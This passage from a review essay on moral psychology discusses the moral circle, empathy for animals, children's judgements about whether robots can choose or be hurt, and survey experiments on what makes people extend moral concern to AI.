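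The study looked mainly at close and distant others rather than at nature and outgroups, and its points had no real value. Still, it suggests thinking of the supposed budget as a limit on money and time, which people have to divide, rather than on how much concern they can profess.

Evidence from unusually generous people is mixed. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with what they give, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary adults. Both altruistic groups had higher total scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale than the ordinary adults. The effective altruists put less weight on loyalty to family than the other participants did, but the organ donors put more weight on loyalty to their own groups. On a second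 questionnaire, however, both kinds of altruist scored below ordinary adults on loyalty. A wide moral circle may come with weaker local ties in some people, but apparently not in everyone.

Competition can also change whether people choose to empathize with an animal. Penn State's *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?* describes an experiment in which 193 people repeatedly chose between sharing the experience of a young adult in a photograph and sharing that of a koala. According to Discover's *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals*, participants tended to pick the human. But when the researchers presented humans and koalas separately and let people either empathize or stay objective, most stayed objective about the human and were more likely to choose empathy for the koala.

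Empathy differs from moral concern, and people may not respond to a photograph of a student as they would to a stigmatized outgroup. Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about studies that force a choice, because someone who picks the human over the koala may be willing to care about both. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, thinks environmental policy would benefit if the public didn't see habitat protection as coming at people's expense. Sometimes it does, as when a new reserve forces farmers off their land, but people don't have to choose when a forest also keeps a town's water clean.

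## What does this research tell us about moral concern for robots and AI?

Unlike a forest, a robot at least seems able to choose. Rottman's own research on robots is about this apparent ability, and it began with whether children think robots can choose, not whether they include robots in the moral circle. Robots suit this question because they obviously follow a program that someone wrote, whereas most people struggle to imagine that an ordinary human action wasn't free.

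### Would a robot spare someone's feelings?

In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard (2019) showed 32 children aged 5 to 7 videos of either Robovie, a humanoid toy about 35 centimetres tall, or a boy called Billy. A narrator explained that Robovie's programming made it play science games and that Billy played them because his parents were scientists. Both always picked the science game, even when other games were in the room.

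The children then predicted what Robovie or Billy would play next. Nearly all of them predicted the science game when there was no reason to avoid it, and a switch to a history game when the science game was broken. But when the science game would hurt another child's feelings, they expected Billy to switch and were split about Robovie. If the two groups were the same size, the published statistics imply that one child in 16 expected Billy to play the hurtful game, compared with seven in 16 for Robovie.

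The children expected Robovie to give up a broken game, so they didn't think its programming determined everything it did. But they were unsure whether it would give up a working game for somebody else's sake. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Robovie didn't care about moral reasons or couldn't recognize them. The children had also never met Robovie, which made its social abilities hard to judge.

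The researchers also asked whether Robovie or Billy "chose to" or "had to" play the game. About half the children said Robovie chose to, but they were similarly divided about Billy. When the game was broken, most said both had to switch. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that young children can see choice even in programmed behaviour. With so few children, though, the even split could also mean that many found the question confusing and guessed.

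The same three researchers ran a larger study with adults as well as children, *Constrained Choice* (2021). In morally neutral situations, children again thought the robot had about as much freedom of choice as a human child, while adults thought it had less. In moral situations, both age groups thought the robot was less free than the child.

### A robot that chooses may still feel nothing

Flanagan and colleagues describe the ability to choose as a foundation for both moral responsibility and rights. But someone could blame Robovie for freely choosing to upset a child without believing that anything could upset Robovie. Choice is part of agency, whereas the 2007 study of minds linked moral rights to experience. The children in the 2019 study predicted how a robot would treat others, which doesn't show how they thought others should treat the robot.

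Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) asked about this more directly in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*. Participants heard about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the version. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew, and how much Drew could do things like plan and remember (agency) or feel things like fear and hunger (experience). The table shows average ratings from 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

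| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: how much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: how much it hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot had a good deal of agency but almost no experience, and they thought Matt hurt it no more than he hurt the toy bear. Adults who thought Drew had more experience also thought Drew was hurt more, but perceived agency made no detectable difference. So adults, at least, don't seem to think a robot can be hurt just because they think it can plan.

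The children thought the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy. They also rated the toy bear's hurt at 2.04 out of 3, so some of them may have been playing along with the story. Pretence probably doesn't fully explain their answers, because they wanted much less punishment for Matt when the victim was the bear (1.56) than when it was the robot (2.43).

In their later experiments, Reinecke and colleagues found that older children were less willing to believe that robots can feel, and also gave them less moral standing. Concern for animals similarly narrows with age. But this age difference may not predict what today's children will think as adults, because they are growing up around far more sophisticated machines than their parents did.

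### How AI researchers cite Rottman

Much of the research on whether people care about AI comes from the Sentience Institute, an American organization that studies how moral concern might extend to animals and AI. Its researchers cite Rottman but make little use of his work.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, write that most people do not yet explicitly regard AIs as subjects of moral consideration. They cite a 2022 Sentience Institute survey and Rottman and colleagues' 2021 study of tree-huggers and human-lovers. The second citation is odd because that study was about nature and human outgroups. AI does not appear in its abstract, so the citation rests on a minor detail at most.

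*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites the tree-hugger study once, again alongside the 2022 survey and for nearly the same claim. That survey, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), doesn't refer to Rottman. It does use a version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, but the scale comes from Crimston, who later worked with Rottman.

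The robot research gets slightly more use. Ladak and colleagues cite the 2021 study with adults to support their prediction that people would care more about AIs that act on moral judgements. They say it showed that children gave more moral consideration to robots they held more morally responsible. The study's main tasks were about choice, so it supports the prediction only indirectly.

Rottman's influence on this literature is therefore slight. The AI studies still test some of the same ideas, especially about mind attribution.

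### What makes people care about an AI?

In the 2024 experiment, Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary AIs each and asked which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The AIs varied at random on 11 features, but each participant saw only seven of these. The table shows how many percentage points more likely participants were to pick an AI that had a feature "to a great extent" than one that didn't have it at all.

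| Feature | Increase |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

Greater intelligence and a social purpose, such as companionship, also increased moral concern for an AI. But four of the five largest effects came from features related to how an AI interacts with people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat, and so care about an AI only to the extent that it seems well-meaning.

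Acting on moral judgements is a form of agency, so this result complicates the idea that moral standing depends on experience. People may likewise rank murderers so low because they think murderers have forfeited moral concern. They might also feel less concern for a robot that wouldn't drop a game to spare a child's feelings.

The experiment doesn't show how much people care about AI overall, because even a participant who thought AIs matter no more than rocks had to pick one from each pair. It also doesn't show whether participants who favoured an AI that expresses emotions believed it felt any. The descriptions covered only outward behaviour, because some people believe machines can't have feelings.

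Pauketat and colleagues addressed this more recently by explicitly describing an AI's feelings. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In some versions Corion was autonomous, turning itself on when a cool breeze came in and deciding to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In others it was sentient, and the breeze gave it intense pleasure. Participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AIs deserve respect and whether considerations of fairness apply to them.

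These descriptions changed what people thought about Corion's mind far more than they changed moral concern. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by about 45 points out of 100. Agreement that people should treat AIs well rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The effect was significant but still small in the two larger experiments that followed. Some of the gap probably arises because the moral concern questions were about AIs in general, so a reader could decide that Corion deserves better treatment without changing their answers.

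Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does, but their evidence seems shaky. In the first two experiments, which tested the capacities separately, autonomy had the larger effects. Sentience had a clearly larger effect in the third experiment but only a slightly larger one in the fourth, which had more participants than the other three combined. An analysis of all four experiments found larger effects for sentience on average, but it pooled moral consideration with other reactions, including mind perception, where the difference in favor of sentience was much larger. In the fourth experiment, either capacity alone raised moral consideration, and adding the other made no detectable difference.

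Autonomy also made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of the three that varied sentience. People may therefore give an AI that sets its own goals both more moral consideration and more suspicion.

The modest effect of sentience fits earlier surveys. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people give more moral consideration to AI systems with subjective experience than to AI systems in general, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. More people agree that AI systems should have moral responsibilities, such as acting fairly, than agree that they should have protections.

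Pauketat and colleagues also report results from the Sentience Institute's nationally representative surveys of Americans. In 2021, 51% thought AI might harm them personally and 65% thought it might harm future generations. These worries had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Many respondents also believed that sentient AI already existed or would exist before 2030. Opinion may well have changed since.

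### Does mind attribution work the same way for AI?

Of Rottman's main themes, mind attribution has the most evidence from research on AI. Adults who see a robot as more capable of experience also think it is easier to hurt, and telling people that an AI is sentient slightly increases their moral concern for AI.

Tree-huggers see minds in animals more readily than human-lovers do, but this habit may not extend to machines. Pauketat and Anthis measured the general tendency to anthropomorphize in 283 Americans by asking, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions and to what extent the average robot has consciousness. People with a stronger tendency saw more mind in current AIs and valued their feelings more. But the tendency didn't reliably predict whether people thought fairness applied to AIs or supported AI rights.

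Other attitudes were better predictors. People cared more about AI if they were science fiction fans, felt positive emotions towards it, or held techno-animist beliefs (roughly, that technology can have a spirit). They cared less if they scored high on substratism, a prejudice against AIs because they aren't made of biological material. Techno-animism overlaps with anthropomorphism, so including both in the analysis may have hidden some of anthropomorphism's effect.

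People may also deny minds to AI when it suits them, as meat-eaters may do with animals. Someone who relies on an AI for tedious work could have a similar motive. This remains a hypothesis, since none of these experiments varied how much participants stood to gain from the AI.

### Would anyone rank AI above human outgroups?

The tree-hugger study's central comparison is untested for AI in these papers, although Pauketat and Anthis collected suitable data. They had participants place 12 entities, including robots, AIs, refugees and people of a different religion, in the zones of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Subtracting each person's rating of refugees from their rating of robots would show whether anyone consistently puts machines ahead of people. Pauketat and Anthis instead analysed total scores and which entities tend to go together.

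Those groupings give some reason to doubt that people who already care about animals will naturally extend their concern to AI next. Ratings of neighbours, refugees, murderers, chimpanzees and chickens tended to rise and fall together, while ratings of robots and AIs formed a separate group with those of apple trees. Total moral expansiveness had a correlation of only 0.30 with support for policies protecting AI, and part of that correlation arises because the total included the ratings of robots and AIs.

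Moral concern for AI may follow the same pattern as moral concern for nature. If so, people who rank AI above refugees should tend to see more mind in AI and less in refugees than other people do. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 framework for research on robots, gives this some theoretical support. It treats dehumanization as the reverse of anthropomorphism, with the same causes working in the opposite direction. For example, people more easily dehumanize someone they consider very unlike themselves. But this doesn't imply that the same person will both anthropomorphize AI and dehumanize refugees.

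The opposite hypothesis is that people see AI as another outgroup. In that case, people biased against foreigners should also tend to be biased against AI, and few of them would rank it first. The 2022 survey only weakly supports this. People who prefer some groups to dominate others scored slightly higher on substratism, with a correlation of 0.16. Pauketat and Anthis had expected a stronger link because the same preference predicts prejudice against animals more clearly.

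### Could purity matter for AI?

None of these studies tested purity directly. Someone may want to protect a forest because it is untouched or because God made it, but neither reason applies well to a chatbot. Concern for purity could even count against AI, because a person who finds it unnatural for machines to imitate people might object to building such machines, whether or not they can suffer.

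The closest evidence comes from the 2022 survey, in which negative emotions towards AI, including disgust, didn't predict moral consideration once the analysis accounted for other attitudes. This evidence is weak because the researchers averaged disgust with fear, anger and other emotions, and because someone can be disgusted by a robot without thinking that it defiles anything.

Techno-animism might be another source of concern about purity. A person who believes machines have spirits could regard some machines as sacred, and might then object to tampering with an AI even if it felt nothing. The survey had no questions about this.

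Children might also learn purity rules about robots from adults, much as seven-year-olds learned to condemn the aliens' harmless acts. But a child could learn that kicking a robot is disgusting without believing that the robot matters for its own sake.
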